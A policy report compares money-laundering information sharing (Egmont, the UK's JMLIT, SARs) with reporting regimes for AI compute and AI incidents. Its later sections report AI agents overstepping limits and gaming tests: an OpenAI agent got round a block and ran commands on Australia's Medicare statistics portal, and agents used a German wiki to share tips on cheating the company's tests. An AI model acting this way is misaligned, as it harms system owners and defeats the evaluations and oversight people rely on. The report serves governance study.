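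Analysts therefore still need to send requests. Within the EU, they use requests to follow up on information already shared under the rule, but outside it a request is usually the only way to get information. If the company that won the hospital contract were in Brazil, country A's analyst would again have to send a request through the Egmont Secure Web and explain her reasons.

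## The UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce

FIUs can exchange only what firms report to them or hand over on request, and each bank sees only its own accounts. Suppose country A in the furniture importer's case is the UK, and the importer's director, Marta Kovač, also runs a haulage firm and a property company, each with a different bank. The importer's bank sees €480,000 arrive and leave within an hour. The haulage firm's bank sees a customer that never seems to buy fuel, and the property company's bank sees some large consultancy fees. Neither the missing fuel purchases nor the fees would look serious alone, and no bank can tell that the same person runs all three companies.

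SARs don't close this gap, because they only carry information from firms to the authorities. The vast majority of British firms interviewed for FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the United Kingdom* (2018) suggested that they got no feedback on the SARs they filed. Spotlight on Corruption (2026), a campaign group, was still asking the government for a better "feedback loop". So the importer's bank may never learn whether its report was useful, and the other two banks may have filed nothing.

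The Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) is a public-private partnership, a standing arrangement in which authorities and firms share information with each other beyond the reports that firms must file. The National Crime Agency (NCA), the Home Office, the City of London Police, the banks' trade body UK Finance and a few banks started it as a pilot in 2015. Membership is voluntary. RUSI's *Expanding the Capability of Financial Information-Sharing Partnerships* notes that such partnerships generally run in parallel with a firm's legal duty to report.

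### Members, meetings and alerts

The taskforce has grown from 12 members to more than 200, according to the National Crime Agency's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships* (2025). Besides banks, they include insurers, phone companies, social media firms, cryptocurrency businesses, accountants and law firms. The taskforce is part of the National Economic Crime Centre (NECC), which the government set up in 2018 inside the NCA, which also houses the UKFIU. NCA staff decide which of the members' proposed cases the taskforce takes up.

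The taskforce's Operations Group works on live investigations. *Multi Agency Collaboration*, an early set of slides about it, describes a weekly meeting at NCA headquarters in London. Vetted staff from 13 banks attended, along with the NCA, the City of London Police, the tax authority HMRC and two anti-fraud bodies. By 2018 investigators were briefing the group on about three cases a week.

The taskforce's expert groups study laundering methods. Their first subjects included trade-based laundering (moving value through false prices or descriptions of goods), corruption, human trafficking and terrorist financing. They use their findings to write alerts that describe warning signs without naming customers, so the alerts can go to banks outside the taskforce. FATF's evaluators found that some of those banks had filed SARs because of the alerts.

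The groups have since changed names, but the alerts continue. NECC (2026) reports 13 alerts in the year to March 2026, three of them about Russian-speaking money launderers or the evasion of sanctions. Another concerned fraudsters who load stolen card details into payment apps on their own phones, which gets them past many of the banks' usual checks. An official on loan from Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, led the work because the fraud depends on how a phone app verifies a card.

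### What section 7 allows

A bank owes its customers confidentiality, so its staff can't describe Kovač's account to a room of police officers and competitors without legal cover. The taskforce relies on section 7 of the *Crime and Courts Act 2013*, the law that created the NCA. Section 7 is a legal gateway, a provision that permits the sharing of information that would otherwise be confidential. According to the official notes to the Act, it does four things:

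- anyone may give the NCA information that serves one of its functions;
- the NCA may use what it receives for one function in carrying out another;
- the NCA may pass information to others, including banks, for a "permitted purpose", such as preventing or detecting crime in the UK or abroad;
- a person who shares information in this way breaches no duty of confidence.

The gateway is wide but voluntary. A bank can decline to answer, and police who need the records must then use a compulsory power, such as a production order from a court. A bank that becomes suspicious during a taskforce case must still file a SAR.

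Data protection law still applies, so a bank must have a lawful reason to share personal data and must share no more than it needs to. The NCA needs HMRC's consent to disclose tax information that came from HMRC. A bank that receives a briefing may pass it on only for a permitted or related purpose and with the consent of the NCA's Director General, who can give it in advance for a whole class of disclosures. This resembles Egmont's rule of prior consent. But Schedule 7 to the Act, which contains these limits, makes wrongful disclosure an offence only for tax, customs and social security information. Someone at a bank who leaked other parts of a briefing might still break other laws, such as the ban on tipping off.

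Section 7 covers information going to and from the NCA, but not information that two banks share directly with each other about a customer. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 separately protects firms subject to the anti-money-laundering rules when they share information this way. It allows a bank to warn another about a customer it has taken action against, or to ask another bank for information about a customer they may have in common.

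The Home Office's *Economic crime information sharing* (2026), a call for evidence on reforming these laws, describes a "culture of caution" in which firms withhold information they could legally share because they fear lawsuits, regulators or reputational damage. It also asks whether other public bodies should have a gateway like section 7. A national compute unit would probably need its own gateway, because the NCA's functions concern crime and most large training runs are legal.

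### From a briefing to a report

Suppose the police take Kovač's case to the taskforce and the NCA accepts it. At the weekly meeting, an investigator gives the Operations Group her name and date of birth, the importer's details, and the payment from country B. He also explains why he thinks the hospital money is stolen, so the banks know what to look for.

Each bank's representative then searches that bank's own records. One finds the haulage firm, with Kovač as a signatory, and sees that it too received money from the company in country B. Another has nothing under her name but finds a property company whose director lives at her address. Most find nothing. The two banks with results tell the NCA, which can now see that the importer is one of three companies.

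The haulage firm's failure to buy fuel gave its bank no reason to report it before, but the bank now has good reason to suspect money laundering and must file a SAR with the UKFIU. Its compliance officer can describe the link to country B and add the taskforce's reference code so that analysts can find the report later. FATF's evaluators reported that SARs from taskforce cases were considered very high quality. To obtain the firm's statements as evidence, the police would normally apply for a production order, and they now know which bank to name.

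Kovač is invented, but a real case from 2023 followed a similar course. The National Crime Agency's (NCA) cybercrime unit was investigating the group behind Reveton with the FBI and the US Secret Service. Reveton was a service that let unskilled criminals infect other people's computers and demand a ransom. According to the NCA, work with the taskforce revealed 11 new subjects and a bank account that investigators hadn't known about. This helped them identify several of the suspects. Police arrested one of them in Spain that year, and he was later extradited to the US.

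### Starting from the data

In 2024 the NCA and several banks began a project called Data Fusion. Banks give the NCA what it calls "bulk but targeted" sets of account and transaction data, and a joint team of officers, bank investigators and data scientists searches them for signs of crime, without necessarily starting from a suspect. The project became permanent in July 2025. Eight large banks take part and five of them lend staff. By spring 2026 the team had sent more than 100 pieces of intelligence to the NCA and other law-enforcement bodies, and more than 50 to banks.

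This could find a network like Kovač's before anyone has reported it, if her banks were among the eight. But the data presumably include many customers whom nobody suspects. The legal basis is again section 7, which Parliament wrote broadly enough to cover both a question about one director and a large file of transactions, although the second intrudes much more on privacy.

### Counting the results

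The NECC reports that in the year to March 2026 the taskforce's work led "directly or indirectly" to 105 arrests and the identification of 326 new suspects and 1,638 accounts linked to crime. It also reports that the authorities identified, restrained, seized or made civil recovery claims for £47.2 million. Because that total includes money that was only identified, it does not show how much was confiscated.

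The table shows figures for the latest year alongside earlier running totals. The 2020 figures come from UK Finance's *Information fusion in the fight against financial crime*, and the 2024 figures come from the National Crime Agency's *National Economic Crime Centre*.

| Period | Accounts identified | Accounts closed | Arrests | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to the 2018 evaluation | 3,369 | over 1,563 | 105 | about £9m |
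| 2015 to June 2020 | not given | 3,400 | 210 | £56m |
| 2015 to December 2024 | over 10,700 | over 8,100 | over 391 | over £248m |
| Year to March 2026 only | 1,638 | not given | 105 | £47.2m |

Between June 2020 and December 2024 the taskforce added about 40 arrests and £43 million a year, so the latest year was unusually good for arrests and about average for money. The Operations Group had taken on 443 cases by the 2018 evaluation, roughly three years in, while the NCA counted just over 1,200 operations after ten years. If cases and operations are the same thing, the yearly number fell slightly as membership grew, probably because the group can discuss only so many cases a week.

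The sums are also small compared with those from SARs. The UKFIU's consent procedure denied suspected criminals £382.6 million in the year to March 2025, about eight times the taskforce's latest total. The two figures cover different years, and some of the money may be counted in both.

None of these numbers measures what the taskforce adds. Suppose investigators bring it 100 cases and make arrests in 40. If they would have made arrests in 35 of those anyway, using court orders and the SAR database, the taskforce led to arrests in five more cases. Police also bring it serious investigations that already have named suspects and assigned officers, which would lead to more arrests than average under any system.

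A comparison group would help measure the taskforce's effect. If more cases qualified than the Operations Group could take, the NCA could choose among them at random and compare arrests, money and time spent between the cases it took and those it didn't. Investigators would no doubt dislike leaving a trafficking case to chance, but urgent cases could be exempt. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), a paper by the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, recommends judging partnerships by funds frozen, cases opened and assets recovered. These are reasonable measures, but without a comparison group they have the same weakness as the NCA's totals.

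### Objections and replies

FATF's evaluators called the taskforce an excellent resource, but said it reached only the largest banks and didn't suit most cases. A launderer could respond by using a small bank. The taskforce has grown from 12 members to more than 200, and its alerts also reach firms outside it. This is a fair answer to the criticism for alerts but a weaker one for live cases, because the membership total doesn't show how many firms sit in the Operations Group, and Data Fusion has only eight banks. Small firms may also find it hard to take part, since the Home Office acknowledges that the patchwork of laws makes sharing particularly costly for them.

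Banks in the taskforce compete with each other but generally not with the customers they discuss. In a similar group of cloud companies, a briefing about one customer's training run could give a competitor valuable information, because several of the largest cloud companies also build AI models or own stakes in companies that do.

Outsiders have few ways to check what the members share. The NCA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from public bodies. A UK government factsheet on the bill that created the agency justified this by the sensitivity of its intelligence, and noted that the Director General would have a duty to publish information about its work. The NCA could release more without compromising live investigations, such as the number of customers whose details it received and the share who turned out to be innocent. A judge may examine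 some of the material if a case reaches court, but nobody outside the taskforce is likely to see it if the case ends with a bank closing an account.

By December 2024 banks had closed about 21 accounts for every arrest, up from about 15 in 2018. Over the same period, closures rose from about 46 to about 76 for every 100 accounts identified. U4's *Public-private partnerships for financial information sharing* lists "derisking", or dropping customers to avoid risk, among the concerns about such partnerships. A bank that has heard a customer's name in a police briefing has an obvious reason to drop that customer, whatever the investigation eventually finds.

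Many account closures are probably justified. One criminal may control dozens of accounts, and closing an account that receives stolen money protects victims even if the police never find its owner. But the published figures don't separate these cases from mistakes. A customer dropped by mistake may get no useful explanation, because the bank can't reveal a suspicious activity report or an investigation. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, the bank may also warn other firms, so the suspicion can affect the customer's next application.

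The NCA reports on its own success, and the words "directly or indirectly" let it count a wide range of results. FATF provides some outside scrutiny. In 2018 its evaluators interviewed police and firms and were impressed, particularly by the quality of the SARs, although the totals in their report presumably came from British authorities. FATF is due to evaluate the UK again in 2027.

### Partnerships in other countries

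The American, Australian and Singaporean arrangements differ mainly in whether the police take part and whether a firm has a choice.

| Arrangement | Who shares with whom | Protection and limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK: JMLIT | Member firms with the NCA, and the NCA with them | Section 7 removes duties of confidence; sharing is voluntary |
| US: section 314(a) | FinCEN asks thousands of financial firms about named suspects; firms report matches | Firms must search and must keep the request confidential |
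| US: section 314(b) | Financial firms with each other | Firms that register with FinCEN and follow its conditions have no civil liability for sharing |
| Australia: Fintel Alliance | AUSTRAC, police, banks and other firms with each other | Secrecy rules in the anti-money-laundering law cover AUSTRAC's information |
| Singapore: COSMIC | Six large banks with each other | A statute protects banks that share in good faith and with reasonable care |

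Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, FinCEN normally sends firms a list of names every two weeks on behalf of investigators. Firms have 14 days to search for accounts from the past year and certain transactions from the past six months. They report only that they have a match, and investigators then need a subpoena or similar order to see the records. These requests reach far more banks than the taskforce does. But a bank that receives only a name can't notice a shared address, as the property company's bank did.

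Section 314(b) lets American firms share information about possible money laundering or terrorist financing without involving the police, much as the UK's 2023 Act does. They may discuss the customer and the transactions, but they can't tell each other that they have filed a suspicious activity report.

Australia's Fintel Alliance, which began in 2017, is the closest to the British model. AUSTRAC, the country's FIU and anti-money-laundering regulator, runs it, and staff from banks and police work alongside its analysts. This puts the FIU at the centre of the partnership, but banks may hesitate to discuss their failings in front of an agency that can penalise them.

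The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched a digital platform called COSMIC in April 2024. The platform covers three risks: shell companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. A bank may share a customer's details only when the customer's behaviour shows enough warning signs, a safeguard that section 7 doesn't contain. The regulator can also use this information in its supervision.

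### Egmont's offer to link them

All five arrangements mainly serve one country, but Kovač's money came from country B and went to country C. The Egmont Group (2026) addressed this in a statement adopted in Baku on 9 July. It agreed to act, "where possible", as "an enabler among national PPPs" (public-private partnerships), with FIUs exchanging what each partnership learns. It prefers cross-border partnerships on particular shared risks, such as fraud or corruption, to a single model for every country. The members also want clear legal bases and, where feasible, protection from liability for firms that take part.

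In Kovač's case the taskforce would discover that the company in country B pays three British firms. The UKFIU could send this over the Egmont Secure Web to country B's FIU, which could brief the banks in its own partnership. One of those banks might find that the company also pays a firm in country D, and that finding would return by the same route. The banks in the two countries would never deal with each other directly.

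According to the Home Office, the UKFIU exchanges SARs with foreign FIUs under section 7, and the taskforce's groups already pass private-sector information across borders. But country B's FIU may have no right to share what it receives with its banks. Even if it can, it would probably need the UKFIU's explicit consent, because Egmont's rules treat silence as consent only for sharing with named authorities, and a commercial bank isn't one.

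The statement sets no deadline, budget or minimum standard for taking part. Under it, FIUs are expected to lead national partnerships, but the NECC runs the British one. Many members may have no partnership to link. UK Finance cites a survey that had found only 23 besides the UK's by 2020. More may form if FATF requires them. The Global Coalition reports that FATF plans to add public-private information sharing to its standards, which would put much more pressure on governments than Egmont's offer does.

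## What governments are told about AI computing today

The Egmont Group can offer to link national partnerships because its members already receive reports that firms have a legal duty to file. Governments hear far less about AI computing. The United States began requiring reports on the largest training runs in late 2023 and drafted rules to make the reports regular, but President Trump revoked the order behind them in January 2025. The EU requires developers to declare their largest models. Most other governments rely on what companies choose to tell them. In 2026, it took almost three months for Australia to learn that one of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into a government website.

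### Checking cloud customers as banks check theirs

When Egan and Heim wrote their proposal in 2023, American export controls kept the most advanced AI chips out of China. But Chinese organisations could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities. A bill in Congress would have banned such rentals, but Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because it could drive customers to suppliers outside American control. Nobody can recall an exported chip, but a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

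One proposal would give cloud companies a bank's duty to know its customers, but only for customers whose computing use exceeds a threshold. The government would review the threshold regularly. It could lower the threshold as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, or raise it as defences against misuse improve.

A provider would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Suppose the threshold were 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and a customer rented the 10,000 chips from the opening section, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At full speed, the chips together perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day. The provider would get the first warning on the sixth day and the second on the tenth, and the total would pass the threshold on the twelfth. If the customer still hadn't passed the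 checks, the provider would end the customer's access.

Egan and Heim doubt that many cases would get that far. A customer who wants thousands of chips has to request them in advance and usually negotiates a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, so the provider would know about the work before it starts. They also expect most customers to stay far below the threshold or go far beyond it, but the threshold would give some developers a reason to stop just short of it.

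The running total also overstates the computation used to train the finished model, because it includes trial runs and work on refining methods. Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total is perhaps two to four times the computation of the final run. A project that totals 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could therefore produce a model whose final run took only 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

The checks resemble those for opening a business bank account. The provider would record the company's registration, its directors, and anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it, and compare these details with official registers. It would also ask what the chips are for and who else will use them. Egan and Heim also support the checks because an AI program would find it harder to rent chips for itself if every customer had to be a real legal entity.

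The provider would report only customers who match a high-risk profile that the government defines. Besides the warning signs in the opening section, the profile might include:

- an entry on a US sanctions or export-control list;
- a base in a country on FATF's high-risk list;
- large flows of data to or from a "country of concern";
- a director or senior manager with a current post at a research institution there.

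The last of these would catch ordinary academics as well as military front companies. A provider afraid of a fine would probably report all of them, much as banks file weak SARs to protect themselves. The reports would go to a new unit in the Commerce Department. Like FinCEN, the unit would be a regulator as well as a receiver of reports, because it could order a provider to stop serving a customer.

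Egan and Heim argue that their scheme protects privacy because the provider never has to look at a customer's code or data. It has the invoice and the order, which shows how the customer wants the chips connected. They concede that the provider often can't verify what a customer says it is doing. Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. Egan and Heim warn that trying to break this privacy could cause a dispute like the one in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to unlock a phone.

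This argument is strong for the model and its data but weaker for everything else. The provider would still collect owners' home addresses and identity numbers, and officials could learn roughly how large a developer's unannounced model is.

### What a cloud company can see

Heim and colleagues looked more closely at what cloud providers already know and proposed four roles for them: protecting AI systems from theft and attack, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Reporting to a government is a separate task that depends on the records. Cloud companies already do something similar under several laws that require them to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

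| What an official might ask | What the provider can consult | Can the provider answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Contract, payments, identity checks | Usually, unless a shell company hides the owner |
| How many chips, and for how long? | Billing records | Yes |
| How much computation? | Chip type, hours, how busy the chips were | Approximately |
| Is it training or inference? | Layout of the cluster, network traffic | Probably |
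| What data went into the model? | Only the customer's own files | No |
| Did the developer test it for dangerous abilities? | Only the customer's own files | No |

Network traffic helps with the fourth question because training and inference use the network differently. In a large training run, the chips exchange results constantly and in a regular rhythm, while in inference, small groups of chips answer separate users and the traffic rises and falls with demand. A customer could try to hide a training run by disturbing this pattern, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to such tricks among the unsolved problems.

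The last two answers might change, because with more research confidential computing might also let a customer prove a single fact, such as that a particular safety test ran, without revealing anything else. Until then, a government that wants to know about testing has to ask the developer. Heim and colleagues point out that developers' reports may be unreliable because companies have growing incentives to obscure the results.

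### The American rules

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. A developer training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP had to tell the government about the training, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. Anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second had to report its location and total computing power.

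These duties would have applied to the 10,000-chip run only if it used mainly biological data. Even at full speed, the run reaches only 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, and its cluster has a tenth of the reportable speed.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal was close to Egan and Heim's scheme but left out American customers. That March, Heim and colleagues argued for including them. If only the developer reports, officials have no second source to check its figures against.

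In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a further rule requiring quarterly reports from developers using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a model and from owners of very large clusters. The reports, which would in effect have been threshold reports, would have included plans for the next six months. Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed. American banks' duty to report rests on an act of Congress, which a president can't revoke alone.

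The federal government seems not to have replaced these duties by December 2026. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposed twice-yearly customer reports to the export-control office that year, which suggests the office wasn't receiving them. The identity checks could still return, because revoking Biden's order didn't affect President Trump's own 2021 order for the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers.

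California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but not to announce training runs. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (September 2026) quotes the founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, as saying that the state laws passed so far would not have covered that episode.

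### What the EU requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. At 40% of top speed, the 10,000 chips would pass the threshold on the 29th day of their 90-day run. But a developer that had planned a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would know from the start that it would pass the threshold, so its two weeks would begin long before the 29th day.

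This is the closest requirement in force to a threshold report for compute, but the developer files it, as if depositors rather than banks had to report large cash deposits. Cloud companies have no matching duty, so if a developer doesn't report, the Commission has to find out some other way before it can classify the model on its own initiative.

Under Article 55 of the Act, developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Nolan gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe cases. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the August 2026 survey, found that Article 55 sets no number of days and requires reports "without undue delay". The staged deadlines come from a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it. A developer that hasn't signed can still be fined for failing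 to report, but it is harder to establish when it broke the rule.

The episode Nolan describes shows how unevenly governments can learn of an incident. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki to share tips on cheating in the company's tests, making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. On 7 September the Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when. Two members of the US Congress had earlier asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases like its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of them said OpenAI refused to answer.

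### Reporting duties in twenty middle powers

The survey covers 20 "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier AI developer. They include the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, but not the United States or China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, accepting only original texts. They recorded a rule as absent only after completing a search, and outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

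A survey of twenty jurisdictions found 101 relevant laws, guidelines and strategies, with 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious AI incidents. Ten of the jurisdictions had no such duty of their own, although France and Germany are covered by EU law. Nine of the 27 provisions apply to the company that built the model. Only three of those are binding and in force, all in the EU, so the survey found no binding duty in force elsewhere for developers to report serious incidents.

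Few of the rules include everything the researchers argue a reporting duty needs to work: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Consequence for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Depends on severity | Fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
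| Brazil: rules for the courts | Courts that use generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective order |
| India: rules for online platforms | Platforms | None | Loss of legal immunity |
| South Korea: financial guidelines | Financial companies | "Immediately" | None |

South Korea's AI law, like the EU's, uses a training-compute threshold, but it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only provision for reporting them is in voluntary guidance from the financial supervisor. The government was consulting on a further notice for developers above the threshold when the survey was published.

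Israel and India use reporting channels that regulators built for something else, such as money laundering or cyberattacks. Reusing these channels saves time, but they can miss incidents that don't fit their original purpose. If an AI system causes harm without a data breach, a service failure or a suspicious payment, there may be no requirement to report it.

The survey is better evidence of what the rules require than of what officials know. The sample includes no binding AI law from Japan, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers also left out defence and national security, where a government might well keep its knowledge of large computing projects. They looked for incident reports, and a legal training run that goes to plan is not an incident, so the findings bear on compute reports only indirectly.

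Every duty in the sample requires an organisation to report on its own model, service or use of AI. No body in the sample is responsible for combining reports from different companies, the way country A's analyst did when she found that a second bank had reported the importer's director.

### A break-in at Medicare's statistics portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent by having it research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got around a block on certain information in the portal.

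Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of official emails and messages that a minister later tabled in parliament. It uses Australian time, in which the break-in happened early on 19 June. The agent had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of its internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

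OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security flaws. Staff found the email the next afternoon during a daily inbox check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, and took the portal offline.

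The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute were told on 19 September. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists sharing information on AI risks as part of the institute's job. The institute came up that day because someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had contacted it, and suggested doing so "as we will get asked when they were advised".

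| Who knew | Period in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently nobody | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 |
| OpenAI | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 |
| Services Australia, but not the AI Safety Institute | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

A fixed contact point in each government would have shortened only the last period. A deadline would have helped more: if OpenAI had been given 15 days from 12 August to report, Australia would have known by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The longest delay was in noticing the break-in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). Reports on chip use wouldn't have helped, because one agent looking up statistics uses very little computing power.

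OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned to inform people even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Banks face a similar choice between reporting early and waiting for fuller information, but in the United States a filing deadline limits how long they can wait.

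Even if Australia had imposed a reporting duty like those in the survey, it might not have covered this case. The researchers counted an incident as serious only if it caused something like death, major damage or a grave breach of rights, and Australian ministers described the impact as minor. But the government had good reason to want to know about the incident, since the same method might have worked on a portal that held patients' records.

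Australia announced on 10 November that it would make incident reports mandatory for frontier AI companies and set up a regulator to enforce this. A government review of the breach had recommended reporting deadlines and reports of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the developer didn't intend. It also proposed exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, points out that the plan doesn't yet have a draft law, a start date or a definition of which companies count. The plan also leaves open whether the government could use a company's own report against it. The good-faith rule settles a similar question for banks. Without such a rule, a developer that fears prosecution may report as little as it can.

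### Links between governments

OpenAI wrote directly to the Australian agency whose website its agent had entered. Under an arrangement like Egmont's, the company would have reported to an office in the United States, which could have told its Australian counterpart.

The EU has gone furthest in centralizing reporting among its members, because the AI Office receives reports for all 27. Developers therefore don't need to work out which national authority to tell, and no equivalent of FIU.net is needed to connect 27 sets of files on frontier models. But being an EU body doesn't oblige the office to inform the Australian or US government.

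Several governments have institutes that test AI models, and in November 2024 these formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first members were the United States, the UK, Japan, Kenya, five other countries and the EU. China was not a founding member. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members have mainly compared testing methods and run joint tests.

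The institutes have technical staff who could understand a report about a training run, but most have no power to demand one. The UK's institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. These tests give the government information of its own. In July 2026 the institute reported 19 cases, in ten test runs, of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. Eleven jurisdictions in the survey have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's has the power to act on what it finds.

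The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The survey found no provision in the treaty aimed at the risks of general-purpose models, so the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the treaty took on no duty specific to those risks.

The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The US government announced both on 25 September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned their next exchange by November. The channel matters because most frontier developers are in these two countries, and neither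 government would need a third country's agreement to use it. But it is only for incidents, so either government could keep quiet about a very large training run without breaking the agreement, as long as nothing went wrong.

Most other governments get this information from the companies rather than from each other. By the time of Kwon's testimony, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. In September it said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour (Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). In most cases, an official who wants to know what OpenAI has reported in another country would have to ask OpenAI.

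## What an international hub for compute reports would need

Under today's rules, no government could easily tell whether a developer had split one training run across several countries. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Robert Trager, director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called for an international reporting regime for AI developers and compute providers. He argued that it would help detect developers who split a run between providers and across borders to avoid scrutiny, according to the initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). He acknowledged that customers would worry about confidentiality and governments about national security. To protect customers, he suggested reporting only metadata where possible, meaning facts about the computing job but not its contents.

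Finance already has most of what a reporting regime for compute would need, though some of it works badly. The conclusions about compute are inferences from the comparison with finance, except where a named author proposes them.

### Something to be suspicious of

A bank clerk knows that she must file a suspicious activity report when she suspects that money comes from crime. But Li and colleagues point out that transaction data alone can't definitively identify a financial crime, so FIUs add tax records and police files. A national compute unit would have a harder task, because a large training run usually involves no crime for the extra records to confirm.

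Export controls and sanctions fill part of the gap. A provider could report a customer that looks like a front for a company on an American blacklist. But other governments don't use the same lists, and a Chinese unit would be unlikely to help enforce chip controls aimed at China. If a hub used one country's export law to define suspicious activity, it would attract only that country's allies.

Governments might more easily agree to treat a customer's false statement as suspicious. Every customer above a certain size would declare who owns it, what it is training and roughly how much computing it expects to use. The provider would report a customer whose use didn't match its declaration, without having to judge whether the model was dangerous. Egan and Heim already want providers to notice when a customer's purchases outgrow the project it described, but their scheme doesn't make the mismatch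 itself the reason to report. This rule would miss a developer that honestly declares a reckless project, but the government would at least have the declaration.

A hub would need a threshold for who must declare a training run, but the thresholds in force differ. The EU's is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and California's is 10<sup>26</sup>, so an office using California's figure would have no record of a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to share with the EU.

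A common threshold would also become outdated. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If all of that came from needing fewer operations, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in two years and 10<sup>23</sup> in four. Ansari draws on finance to argue that regulators should recalibrate reporting thresholds over time and keep them out of legislation. But the best-known financial threshold, the general American one for cash, has stayed at $10,000 since the 1970s. A hub could put its threshold in an annex that technical officials can change without reopening the treaty.

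### One office that can ask questions

Egmont's rule of one FIU per jurisdiction would be worth copying, but the offices that might receive compute reports vary more than FIUs do. They include an export-control office in the United States, a testing institute in the UK and a regulator that Australia hasn't yet set up. The EU's AI Office already acts for 27 countries, so the EU would presumably have one seat in a compute hub, although its member states have 27 FIUs in Egmont.

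A compute unit would need the power to question developers as well as cloud companies, because cloud companies can't see a customer's safety tests. It could usually ask a developer directly why it rented twice the chips it declared, and in many cases the explanation will be ordinary. This part of the job is easier than an FIU's, because an FIU analyst can't question a suspect without warning him.

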